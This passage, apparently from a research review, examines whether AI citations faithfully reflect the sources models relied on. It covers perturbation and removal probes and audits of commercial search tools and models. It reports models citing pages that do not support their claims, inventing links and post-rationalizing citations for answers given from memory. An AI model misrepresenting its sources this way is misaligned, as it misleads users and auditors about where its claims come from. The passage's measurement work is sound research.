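Some search agents learn by reinforcement, earning a reward when an automatic check finds their final answer correct. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether this training also makes citations more faithful, using three agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model. The table gives attributable rates for the main version of the probe.

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
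|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

In eleven of the twelve comparisons with the base model, the difference was within statistical error. In the other, R-Search did 3.0 percentage points worse than the base model on RAGTruth.

The likely reason is that the reward does not depend on citations. It is based on comparing the final answer with a reference answer, and R-Search also rewards steps in the search. An agent that answers correctly is therefore not penalized for citing the wrong passage.

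Khan and Bhuyan estimate that they would probably have detected a change of about seven points. On NQ, seven points is half the base model's rate, so the experiment makes a large improvement unlikely but does not rule out a modest one. On RAGTruth, the base rate is too low for any improvement to reach seven points.

The test also differed from the agents' training, in which they learned to search several times. Here they received five fixed passages and could not search for more. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52 percent of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37 percent for the base model. The results may not hold when an agent cites pages it found through its own searches.

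### What a moved citation means

The probe measures how easily copying words into a passage leads a model to cite it. This is not quite the same as measuring whether the model used its source, because a model that cites the doctored passage may only be following the instruction to answer from the passages, which now contain those words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but have not checked by hand how often it occurs.

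A model might also take a fact from one passage and then choose the citation by a cruder process. Abbas and colleagues describe a study by van Dort and Heuss (2026) in which a model with 8 billion parameters selected citations by shallow rules of thumb, in parallel with writing the answer. If that happens here, a moved citation shows careless labeling but doesn't necessarily mean that the model answered from memory.

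The probe can also miss unfaithful citations. A model may answer from memory, cite the most obvious passage, and keep citing it when someone plants words elsewhere. The true share of unfaithful citations could therefore be higher or lower than 14 percent. That figure also comes from one small model, one prompt, and planted words that always appear at the end of a passage.

### Changing a fact

Altering the facts in the passages tests whether a model's answer depends on them. In the false-date experiment by Abbas and colleagues, a model that still gave the true date must have drawn on memory. By this test, 1.2 percent of claims came from memory in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, and 13.3 percent in the 14-billion-parameter version. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had the highest rate, at 15.7 percent. In the four largest models, 89 to 100 percent of the claims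 from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims taken from the passages.

The rate rises with the size of the change. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 4.6 percent when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, 8.2 percent at 18 to 40 years and 16.3 percent at 120 to 200 years. The model seems to answer from memory more often when a passage looks implausible, so the test may overstate how often it does so with ordinary passages.

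An early version of the experiment changed dates in the passages but not in their titles. A model could still read the true year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics", and its answer was then counted as coming from memory. Correcting this roughly halved the rates of answers attributed to memory.

Abbas and colleagues also used an entailment classifier to try to identify claims that came from memory, but it did no better than chance. They attribute this to a model citing passages that agree with what it answers from memory. That cannot explain this result, because the altered passages contradicted the claims from memory, so a competent classifier should have rejected them. It is a real problem with unaltered passages, where a correct citation passes any support check even if the claim came from memory.

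A model that can answer from memory doesn't always do so. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce 220 of the values without any passages, but in 191 of those cases it followed the altered passage when given one. When the passage and the model's memory agree, as they usually do, either is enough to produce the answer, so it may not be possible to tell which one the model used.

### Removing a source

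Instead of altering a source, a researcher can delete it and see whether the answer changes. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, built this test into a system that answers questions requiring facts from two Wikipedia articles. The system gives a model with 3 billion parameters ten passages, of which it may cite two. It then removes each passage in turn, generates a new answer and calculates an influence score:

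*φ* = 0.8 × Δ*a* + 0.2 × Δ*c*.

Δ*a* is the change in the answer's words, from 0 if the old and new answers contain the same words to 1 if they have none in common. Δ*c* is the same measure for the set of citations. A passage counts as influential if its score is at least the median for that question, or a fixed minimum if that is higher. Each passage then gets one of four labels:

| | Influential | Not influential |
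|---|---|---|
| **Cited** | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| **Not cited** | Uncited influential | Low influence |

Faizan and Alharthi ran the system on 7,405 questions. It answered 53.5 percent correctly, and its citations matched the expected articles with an average *F*<sub>1</sub> of 71.6 percent. Neither figure measures whether the cited articles influenced the answers. The removal test needs about eleven answers per question, so they switched it off for this run. Their evidence on influence comes from a single example.

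The model was asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It correctly identified both as American and cited the right two articles. In the removal test, one cited article counted as used and the other as a hallucinated citation, while seven of the eight uncited passages counted as influential. Faizan and Alharthi suggest that passages about other American filmmakers reinforced the answer.

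A simpler explanation is that the test was probably measuring unstable wording more than use of evidence. The scores averaged 0.97 out of a possible 1, so removing almost any passage changed nearly every word of the answer. With that average, no passage can have scored below 0.65, including the supposedly hallucinated citation.

An unchanged answer is not conclusive either. Suppose the model gives a word a probability of 0.9 with a passage and 0.6 without it. The passage has a clear effect, but the model chooses the same word both times.

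A removal test also needs a control, because deleting any material can change an answer. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz, 2026) studies an agent that explores a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and other entities with text attached. The study used 25 questions that the model could not answer without the graph.

| Material available to the agent | Correct answers |
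|---|---|
| Everything | 19 of 25 |
| Everything except the cited entities | 9 of 25 |
| Everything except an equal number of random uncited items | 21 of 25 |
| Only the cited entities | 17 of 25 |

The agent clearly needed much of what it cited. It may also have needed uncited material, but the drop from 19 to 17 correct answers could be chance. Two other versions of the agent, with stricter citation rules, fell from 20 and 18 correct answers to 7 and 6 when only the cited entities remained. They got 15 and 16 when they could still move through the whole graph but read only the cited text, so much of the drop came from losing the paths through the graph that led to the evidence.

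### When two sources contain the same fact

Suppose two retrieved passages both date George Harrison's album to November 1968. If a researcher deletes only one, the model can still get the date from the other, so each passage appears unnecessary even if the model couldn't answer without at least one of them.

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in long documents with charts and tables. One report gives the share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections (92 percent) in a chart and a sentence on page 7, and again in both forms on page 34. The benchmark lists only the chart on page 7 as the source. For questions that models had answered correctly, Yuan and colleagues covered either the listed source or every copy of the fact they had found.

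| Model | Questions | Still correct with the listed source covered | Still correct with all known copies covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% |

For 41 to 56 percent of these answers, covering the listed source made no difference, but covering every copy of it led to a wrong answer. A test that removes only one source would have missed that these answers depended on the document. All of these questions had a copy of the source by design, compared with about one in five in a broader sample from the same benchmark.

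Covering every copy shows whether an answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model read, so it cannot show whether a citation to page 34 is faithful. What the model learned in training may also act as a copy, and nobody can cover that. In tests by Abbas and colleagues, removing single passages was a weak way to tell whether a claim came from memory or from the text. It scored between 0.54 and 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

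### Following a claim through a summary

Some systems shorten the retrieved text before the writing model sees it. A citation may then point to a summary that another model wrote, so the reader also needs a link from the summary to the original passage. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026) gives the example of an answer that Virginia has 34 state parks. The answer cites a summary containing that figure, but there is no record of the figure's source.

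Mody scored the same citations against both the text given to the writing model and the original sources. The table shows citation precision on 944 questions.

| Text given to the writing model | Length compared with original | Precision against that text | Precision against original sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full passages | 100% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Selected sentences | 26% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Summary written by a model | 8% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
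| Passages with words deleted | 26% | 0.53 | 0.10 |

The selected sentences keep their source numbers, so their citations can be traced directly to the original. The summaries have no such numbers, so Mody ranked the original sentences by how many words they shared with a summary and had an entailment classifier test the top ten. If no single sentence entailed the summary text, the citation scored zero.

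The gap between 0.86 and 0.12 shows that agreement with a summary cannot be used to measure support from the sources. Some of the other 88 percent of citations may still be supported, because the search can miss a paraphrase and rejects a summary that correctly combines two sentences. The last row suggests that such misses are common, because that method only deletes words from the original text yet scores even lower than the summaries.

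The same classifier traced the sentences and scored the citations, so its errors could affect both steps. A check with another classifier on 100 questions gave a similar gap, 0.78 against 0.14, but no person has verified the scores. Mody measured support throughout and did not test whether the writing model relied on the text it cited.

### Quotations and inferences

A system could also record how it used each source. *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to attach to every sentence of an answer the source document, the exact sentence in it, and a label for how the answer used that sentence. The label is "quotation" if the answer repeats the source sentence, "compression" if it condenses it, and "inference" if it draws a conclusion from it. The table shows how well four models matched the reference annotations, which GPT-4o drafted and experts checked.

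| Model | Quotation (*F*<sub>1</sub>) | Compression (*F*<sub>1</sub>) | Inference (*F*<sub>1</sub>) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 65.3 | 25.8 | 29.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.7 | 7.7 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5 | 27.4 | 14.8 | 3.6 |

All 15 models in the comparison traced quotations better than inferences. GenProve is Qwen3-8B further trained on the same kind of annotations, which gives it an advantage over the others. The gap between quotations and inferences fits *Citation Failure in LLMs* (2025), which found that every model it tested had trouble citing correctly when an answer required reasoning across several documents.

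The very low scores for inference overstate how hard it is to find the evidence, because a model gets credit only if the document, sentence and label all match. In one example, about the $44 billion purchase of Twitter, the model found the right sentences but confused inference with compression, so it got no credit. The annotations record where people found support for a sentence, so a model could match them perfectly without having used those sources to write its answer.

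### When does reliance matter?

Someone checking a single fact has little need to know how the model arrived at it. If the cited page establishes the claim, the reader has good reason to believe it, even if the citation is post-rationalized. A historian may likewise write a date from memory and then look up a reference for it.

A passage can confirm a claim that it did not produce, just as a birth certificate confirms a date of birth that the writer already knew. Abbas and colleagues disagree. A better objection is that a model looking for agreement may ignore passages that contradict its answer. However, a judge who sees all the retrieved passages, as in CiteEval, can notice this without measuring whether the model relied on the passages it cites.

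Reliance matters more to people who have to maintain or audit a system. When a hospital replaces a dosing guideline, the new document should correct the model's answers if the model was taking the dose from the old one. But a model that was answering from memory, and citing the guideline because the two agreed, may keep giving the old dose. An engineer investigating a wrong answer also needs to know whether to correct the document, the search or the model. Reliance also matters to a publisher paid according to how much its articles contribute to answers, because a count of supporting citations could credit articles the model never used.

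In law and medicine, readers need cited sources to support the system's claims, and may also benefit from evidence that the system relied on those sources. Wallat and colleagues argue that documents in these fields can be too complex for a simple support check, and *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) warns that unfaithful citations there could lead to misplaced trust. But a model can rely on a court judgment and still misread it, so readers still need to check the source.

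An operator can estimate how often a system relies on its documents by altering some of them and asking the same questions again. Deciding whether a particular citation is faithful is harder. Without rerunning the question, Abbas and colleagues tried to detect claims the model made from memory by using changes in its word probabilities. At best, 45 percent of the resulting warnings were correct.

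## What do audits of current systems find?

Audits of commercial systems mostly check whether cited links work and whether the linked pages support the claims, because outside auditors cannot rewrite a web page to see whether ChatGPT changes its answer. Recent audits find that most links work but that many of the linked pages do not support the claims. For individual models, the share of citations that fail a support test ranges from about 8 percent in one audit to 76 percent in another.

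### Working links, relevant pages, unsupported facts

In May 2026, Onweller and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC published an audit of 14 models. They ran each model in a research agent with web search and gave it instructions that set the citation format and a minimum amount of searching. The results therefore describe the models inside PwC's agent, not the search products their makers sell.

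The audit has three stages:

1. **Parsing.** A program finds the links and footnotes in each report, splits the text into sentences and pairs each sentence with its citations. This stage uses no language model, so it gives the same result every time.
2. **Fetching.** A web reader that can run the scripts on a page retrieves each cited address.
3. **Testing.** Each pair of a sentence and a citation gets three pass-or-fail scores. "Link Works" records whether the page loaded. For "Relevant Content", a model judges whether the page is on the same topic as the sentence. For "Fact Check", a model looks for the sentence's facts, numbers and dates on the page.

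The questions came from a pool of 130, drawn from two existing benchmarks. In the table, "reports" is the share of questions for which the model produced a report with valid citations.

| Model | Reports (%) | Link works (%) | Relevant (%) | Facts supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
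| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Codex | 100.0 | 96.9 | 91.9 | 54.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 98.9 | 88.3 | 51.8 |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7 | 100.0 | 64.9 | 51.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0 | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0 | 94.7 | 82.9 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
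| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0 | 80.8 | 60.6 | 34.3 |
| OSS-120B | 40.0 | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

Twelve of the 14 models exceed 94 percent on working links. The 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all exceed 80 percent on relevance, but their support scores run from 39 to 77 percent. Relevance is a poor guide to support. GPT-5.4, for example, ranks second on relevance but tenth on support.

Newer versions did not reliably score higher on support. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 7 points above Sonnet 4.5. Small differences mean little because each model probably answered fewer than 130 questions. Every figure in the "reports" column is a multiple of one thirtieth (83.3 percent is 25 of 30), which a set of 130 could not produce. If each model answered 30 questions, Pixtral's perfect link score is based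 on five reports.

### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues noticed that the OpenAI models gave the most citations and had lower support than the best Claude models. They suspected that a model working from many pages mixes up which fact came from which page. To test this, they gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 limits ranging from 2 to 150 tool calls (requests to search or open a page).

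| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, facts supported (%) | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

Link validity and relevance both stayed above 92 percent throughout. Support fell by an average of about 42 percentage points, which the paper reports as "percent". GPT-5.4 lost 62 points and Claude lost 22.

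More than half of GPT-5.4's decline came between 2 and 10 calls, and another third came between 100 and 150. The fall between 10 and 100 calls was less than nine points.

Some of these percentages probably rest on very few citations. A score of 78.6 percent requires at least 14 citations (11 out of 14), and at that size the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 52 to 92 percent. Claude's 80.0 percent could come from as few as five citations. Its score fell at almost every step, which makes pure chance less likely, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

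The depth experiment's results also fit poorly with those of the main audit. In the main audit, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2 percent, lower than at any depth in the experiment. GPT-5.4 scored 47.7 percent, higher than at every depth except the shallowest. Something other than the amount of searching, perhaps the choice of questions, must affect the scores.

Even if support does fall with search depth, information overload is only one possible explanation. A model that has searched more may write a longer report, make more specific claims or combine facts from several pages. A judge that checks one page at a time tends to mark these combined claims as unsupported. To isolate overload, researchers could give a model the same useful pages each time, vary the number of irrelevant ones and ask for a report of fixed length.

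### Which way does each design choice push the score?

Several of the audit's rules make the support score lower than a more lenient test would, and a few make it higher.

| Rule | Effect on the support score |
|---|---|
| A citation at the end of a passage covers all the uncited sentences before it | Usually lowers it, because the writer may have meant the citation for the last sentence only |
| The judge checks each citation separately | Lowers it when a claim needs two sources |
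| A verdict of "uncertain" is a failure | Lowers it |
| Facts "consistent" with the page pass | Raises it, because a page can be consistent with a fact without establishing it |
| Sentences with no citation to inherit are left out | Raises it, compared with counting them as unsupported |

The relevance judge read only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. This probably lowers scores only slightly, since a page's topic is usually clear from its opening.

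The same limit would matter much more for the support judge. The paper mentions the cut only for relevance and describes the support judge as comparing the sentence with "retrieved source content", but in the published algorithm both judges receive the same page text. If the support judge also received only the first 5,000 characters, it would have marked a figure on page 40 of a long report as absent, and an accurate citation would have scored high on relevance but low on support. Rerunning the support test on the full text of a sample of failed citations would show whether the cut caused the failures.

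The effect of judge error on the scores is unknown in size and direction. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the support judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, but they do not report how often the reviewers agreed with it. Even with 90 percent agreement on 100 verdicts, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83 to 94 percent. The scores cannot be corrected without separate rates for wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected citations.

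These rules apply to all 14 models, so they distort the ranking less than the scores themselves, but they do not affect every model equally. A model that cites once at the end of each paragraph has more sentences tested against a page it did not cite for them than a model that cites after every sentence.

### Citing the wrong document

A simpler failure is pointing to the wrong document altogether. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025) describes an early test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. Every excerpt was easy to trace, since an ordinary Google search returned the original article within the first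 three results.

In a test where AI search tools had to identify the source of a text, they were wrong on more than 60 percent of queries, according to Fortune (2025). eWeek gives error rates from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok 3. Some publishers in the sample blocked the tools' crawlers, which may explain some failures, but the tools usually guessed instead of declining to answer. Some tools invented links or cited copies of an article on other sites. These rates are not comparable with a support score, which measures whether a source the system has already chosen supports a claim.

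In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong gave three open-weight models unsolved biomedical research questions and access to ten databases. Over 99 percent of the cited identifiers led to a real record, but some led to the wrong document. A first count of made-up identifiers was more than ten times too high because it treated temporary server refusals as missing records. GLM-5.1 did worst, with only 84.7 percent of its identifiers resolving. Most of the identifiers it invented were clinical-trial numbers.

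GLM-5.1 was also the main judge of whether each cited paper supported the claim, based on the paper's title and abstract. Claude Opus 4.7 was the second judge.

| Model that wrote the answer | Citations judged | Full support (%) | Partial support (%) | No support (%) | No support, second judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2 | 45.8 | 13.1 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8 | 49.9 | 20.2 | 13.0 |
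| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1 | 39.2 | 56.7 | 64.9 |
| **All** | 4,649 | 37.4 | 46.7 | 15.9 | 10.6 |

The headline figure of 15.9 percent without support mostly describes DeepSeek-V4, which supplied 72 percent of the citations. Giving each model equal weight raises it to 30.0 percent. Partial support matters even more. If only full support counted as a pass, 62.6 percent of the citations would fail, about the same as GPT-5 Mini's failure rate in the PwC audit. (The paper's text puts partial support at 28.1 percent, but the figures in its table add up correctly and match the results for the individual models.)

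Judging citations from abstracts can miss evidence in the body of the paper, but this does not explain all the failures. When Jeong had 149 citations judged again with the full text, 16.1 percent still had no support. Non-specialists who checked a sample flagged fewer citations than the models did, and no biomedical experts have checked the results.

Jeong also had a language model write reference answers to 1,969 of the questions. Nearly all the papers cited in those answers existed, but about 74 percent of roughly 360 checked citations did not support the claims they were attached to. Jeong therefore did not use these answers as a standard for judging citations.

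### Claims that go beyond the page

An answer can cite the right document and still overstate or reverse what it says. Seo and colleagues sorted citations by the kind of mismatch. They took 400 questions from each of 28 Stack Exchange communities, on subjects such as medicine, law, travel and programming. Between 26 March and 9 April 2026, they put all 11,200 questions to ten models from five companies, all with web search. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, compared each passage in the answers that carried a citation with up to 50,000 characters of the cited page.

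| Category | What the judge found | Share of 761,495 citations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The page contains the claim | 61.2 |
| Amplified | The page makes the claim with less certainty or a narrower scope | 7.1 |
| Contradicted | The page argues the opposite | 1.1 |
| Misattributed | The page has related content, but the claim belongs to another context | 6.1 |
| Fabricated | The main claim is not on the page | 24.5 |

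"Fabricated" here describes how the claim relates to the page and does not mean that the page is fake. The 30.6 percent failure rate covers only the last two categories. Seo and colleagues exclude amplified and contradicted claims because a reader who opens the page can at least find the point under discussion. This rule is lenient, since a contradicted claim is worse for the reader than a missing one. If every claim without full support counts as a failure, the rate is 38.8 percent.

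Anthropic's models had a much lower failure rate (12.9 percent) than Perplexity's (28.2), Google's (31.9), xAI's (41.6) or OpenAI's (43.8). Models from the same company usually had similar rates, and Seo and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the variation in this score to the company. They suggest each company's search system matters more than its choice of model. Perplexity is a counterexample, with failure rates of 18.0 percent for its reasoning model and 34.1 percent for its standard one.

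The way the study extracted citations may account for some of the gap between companies. OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity mark citations inside the answer, so the study took the two sentences before each marker, which can include a sentence the citation was not meant to support. For Anthropic, the study lists "cited_text" as the extracted unit, a field that holds an excerpt from the source page in Anthropic's API. If the judge received this excerpt instead of the model's own sentence, it was comparing the page with its own text, and a low failure rate would be almost guaranteed.

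Even a low failure rate per citation can affect many answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 13.1 percent of citations but averaged 12.7 citations per answer, so 62.9 percent of its cited answers contained at least one failure. If failures were independent, that share would be about 83 percent, so they seem to cluster in certain answers. The paper's claim that up to 96 percent of users meet a misleading citation is based on the share of one Grok model's answers, not a count of users. The figure also includes accurate citations to unsuitable types of sources.

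Seo and colleagues could not retrieve the pages for 36.8 percent of citations, most often because forums and social sites blocked their crawler. For this reason, they consider their failure rates lower bounds. That is plausible for their source-quality score, but there is no evidence that answers misrepresent forum posts more often than other pages.

### Statements without a citation

A score that examines only citations misses everything an answer states without one. Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, addressed this with two grids. Both have a row for every statement in the answer and a column for every source it lists. The citation grid marks which sources each statement cites, and the support grid marks which sources a judge, GPT-5, found to support it. Three of the audit's eight scores come from these grids:

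- **Citation accuracy** is the number of cells marked in both grids divided by the number marked in the citation grid.
- **Citation thoroughness** is the same number divided by the number marked in the support grid.
- **Unsupported statements** are those relevant to the question that no listed source supports, as a share of all relevant statements.

In the paper's example, an answer has seven citations, four of them correct, so its accuracy is 4/7, or 57 percent. The support grid has ten marks, so its thoroughness is 4/10, or 40 percent.

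Venkit and colleagues collected answers from nine public systems by running scripts in a browser, so they tested what ordinary users see. The table gives results as of 27 August 2025 for five research agents and for GPT-5's ordinary web search.

| System | Citations per statement | Citation accuracy (%) | Citation thoroughness (%) | Unsupported statements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 1.4 | 79.1 | 87.5 | 12.5 |
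| YouChat deep research | 0.8 | 72.3 | 83.5 | 74.6 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 0.3 | 62.1 | 13.2 | 90.2 |
| Perplexity deep research | 0.2 | 58.0 | 9.1 | 97.5 |
| Gemini deep research | 0.2 | 50.3 | 27.1 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5 web search | 0.4 | 31.4 | 17.9 | 58.9 |

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2026), the version published at ICLR, reports citation accuracy of 40 to 80 percent. GPT-5's web search scores below that range. Gemini's figure is 50.3 percent in the 2025 table but 40.3 percent in the accompanying text.

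The figures for unsupported statements need care because they are hard to reconcile with those for citation accuracy. Perplexity's agent wrote about 30 statements per report, of which 22.5 percent, or about seven, were relevant to the question. If 97.5 percent of those had no support, an average report contained almost no supported relevant statements. But the agent also made about six citations per report, and 58 percent of them were accurate. Both results can hold only if nearly all the accurate citations belong to statements classed as irrelevant, or if individual reports differ greatly from the averages.

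GPT-5's low rate is also doubtful. Its scores for relevant statements, necessary sources and thoroughness are all exactly 87.5 percent, and its unsupported share is the remaining 12.5 percent. Four differently defined scores would rarely line up like that, so a copying error is possible.

About 15 percent of the cited pages were unreadable, and Venkit and colleagues left them out, so a statement whose only evidence was behind a paywall would count as unsupported. The judge's verdicts correlated at 0.62 with human verdicts on 100 checks, which Venkit and colleagues describe as moderate agreement.

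### Why do the figures differ?

How uncited sentences are treated can by itself change a score severalfold. For example, a paragraph might have four sentences and one citation, placed after the fourth. The cited page supports the third and fourth sentences but contains nothing about the first two.

| Score | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Citation recall, as Liu and colleagues define it | Every sentence, with uncited ones failing | 1 of 4 (25%) |
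| Support in the audit by Onweller and colleagues | All four sentences against the page | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Supported statements in the audit by Venkit and colleagues | Every relevant statement against all listed sources | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Citation accuracy in the same audit | The sentence with the citation | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Fidelity in the audit by Seo and colleagues | The last two sentences, as one unit | 1 of 1 (100%) |

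Another option is to follow the meaning of the text instead of its layout. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for research reports, uses a model to find the earlier sentences on which an uncited sentence depends. The uncited sentence then inherits their citations. This suits a conclusion that draws on evidence from two paragraphs earlier. In the example above, the first three sentences would inherit nothing, because no citation comes before them.

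Scores also depend on how strict the judge is about details, and five models that appear in two of the audits show how much those scores can differ.

| Model | Facts supported, Onweller and colleagues (%) | Citations without a fidelity failure, Seo and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.9 | 87.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.7 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.5 | 66.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.2 | 70.0 |
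| GPT-5 Mini | 38.9 | 55.2 |

The levels differ by 16 to 28 points, but nine of the ten pairs of models rank in the same order in both audits. Seo and colleagues told their judge to assess the main claim and treat incidental details as secondary. In their audit, an added number that materially changes the claim can count as "amplified", which is not a failure. Onweller and colleagues told their judge to check numbers and dates, and counted a fact missing from the page as a failure. Their judge may also have been given less of each page.

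The questions also differ. The Stack Exchange questions often have an established answer that many pages repeat. Jeong's questions have no settled answer, so a cited paper may address only part of a claim. More than half of the questions in *DeepTRACE* concern public controversies, and some, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", assume a conclusion. An answer to such a question may contain general arguments that no single page states.

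### What holds across the audits

Citations to real pages that do not support the claim are a larger problem than citations to pages that do not exist. Onweller and colleagues and Jeong both found this, using different models, questions and judges, and Jeong's result held with a different judge. Seo and colleagues found more dead links than either study, from 2.1 percent of citations for the best model to 15.5 percent for the worst, but their 30.6 percent failure rate excludes pages they could not read. The share of unsupported citations remains uncertain because it depends heavily on what counts as support.

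Audits also repeatedly find large differences between systems, and larger models do not reliably perform better. Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model, did better than Claude Sonnet in both audits that tested them, although in one the gap was under a point.

All these figures describe models from 2025 and early 2026. Newer models do not necessarily use sources more carefully. Singha Roy and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5, a later model, rarely opened the documents it cited.

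The finding that more searching reduces support is less clear in Seo and colleagues' data, where answers with more than 20 citations failed less often (28.2 percent) than answers with five or fewer (33.7 percent). The mix of models may explain this difference, because Claude Sonnet cites heavily and rarely fails. Comparing models from the same company shows no consistent pattern. Perplexity's standard model cited more than its reasoning model and failed nearly twice as often, while Claude Sonnet cited more than twice as much as Claude Haiku and failed at almost the same rate.

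In *DeepTRACE*, GPT-5's deep research mode made roughly 200 citations per report and its web search mode about 14, yet deep research cited far more accurately (79.1 against 31.4 percent). The two modes may differ in much more than the amount of searching. Only Onweller and colleagues varied the search limit while keeping the model fixed, so the other audits do not refute their result. Those audits are still evidence against a general rule that an agent cites less accurately the more it searches.

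## How can resolution and support be improved?

The methods with a guarantee mostly improve resolution, although the audits found that support is the bigger problem. A program can ensure that a citation points to an existing source, but not that the cited passage supports the claim. Methods for improving support rely on a judge or on the model's own accuracy, and they often remove true content along with errors.

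| When it acts | Method | What it raises by construction | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| During writing | Accept only identifiers of retrieved passages | Resolution of markers | Support |
| During writing | Copy a source sentence before each claim | Resolution, and the share of sentences with a citation | Whether the claim follows from the sentence |
| After writing | Remove or replace links that fail a check | Resolution of links | Support |
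| After writing | Replace a wrong reference with a real one | Resolution of references | Support, and whether the system used the work |
| After writing | Delete statements that a judge rejects | Support, as that judge measures it | Completeness, which usually falls |
| In training | Reward supported citations | Nothing | Anything the reward does not measure |

### Restricting what a model can cite

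The simplest method is to number the retrieved passages and accept only those numbers as citations. A program can delete any other citation number or prevent the model from writing it. Every remaining citation then resolves to a passage that the search returned.

Anthropic's *Citations*, a guide for developers, describes a version of this for Claude. Software splits the supplied documents into sentences, and each citation in the response identifies its source by a range of characters in plain text or a range of pages in a PDF. In the guide's example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." Claude answers that the grass is green and cites the first 20 characters.

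In an earlier version of the guide, Anthropic described the citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents. The guarantee covers only the location, so if Claude answered that the grass is blue and pointed to the same 20 characters, the pointer would still be valid. In the current guide, Anthropic also warns that a value may come back without a citation, especially when the developer asks for structured data only.

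For web search, Rao and colleagues propose letting a system cite only pages it has visited. This would stop it from inventing addresses, but a page could still go offline later. *ATTRICITE* (2026) applies a similar rule to scholarly references. It trains a small model to find the paper cited in a passage from a published article. The model must choose a paper it has retrieved from the Semantic Scholar database, so the chosen paper exists, but it can be the wrong one.

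### Writing the reference before the claim

A model can also select its evidence before writing each claim. *Ground Every Sentence* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ReClaim, which alternates between copying sentences from a source and writing a claim based on them. ReClaim uses two versions of Llama-3-8B. One is given the question and all the passages and selects the next reference. The other writes the next claim with access to the references selected so far, but not the full passages.

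A constraint on the first model keeps its quotations exact. Software arranges all the source sentences in a tree that branches wherever they differ. Suppose the sources contain "The album came out in November 1968" and "The album was a film soundtrack". Once the model has written "The album", it can continue only with "came" or "was", and it must finish the sentence it has started.

The table compares ReClaim with the same base model prompted to cite passages in the usual way. "Support" is the share of sentences that their citations entail, and "content" is the share of expected answers or key claims that the response includes.

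| Question set | Support, usual method (%) | Support, ReClaim (%) | Content, usual method (%) | Content, ReClaim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 54.7 | 92.1 | 55.2 | 53.5 |
| ELI5 (requests for explanations) | 42.8 | 89.9 | 20.5 | 17.8 |
| ExpertQA | 51.4 | 90.1 | 20.2 | 14.0 |

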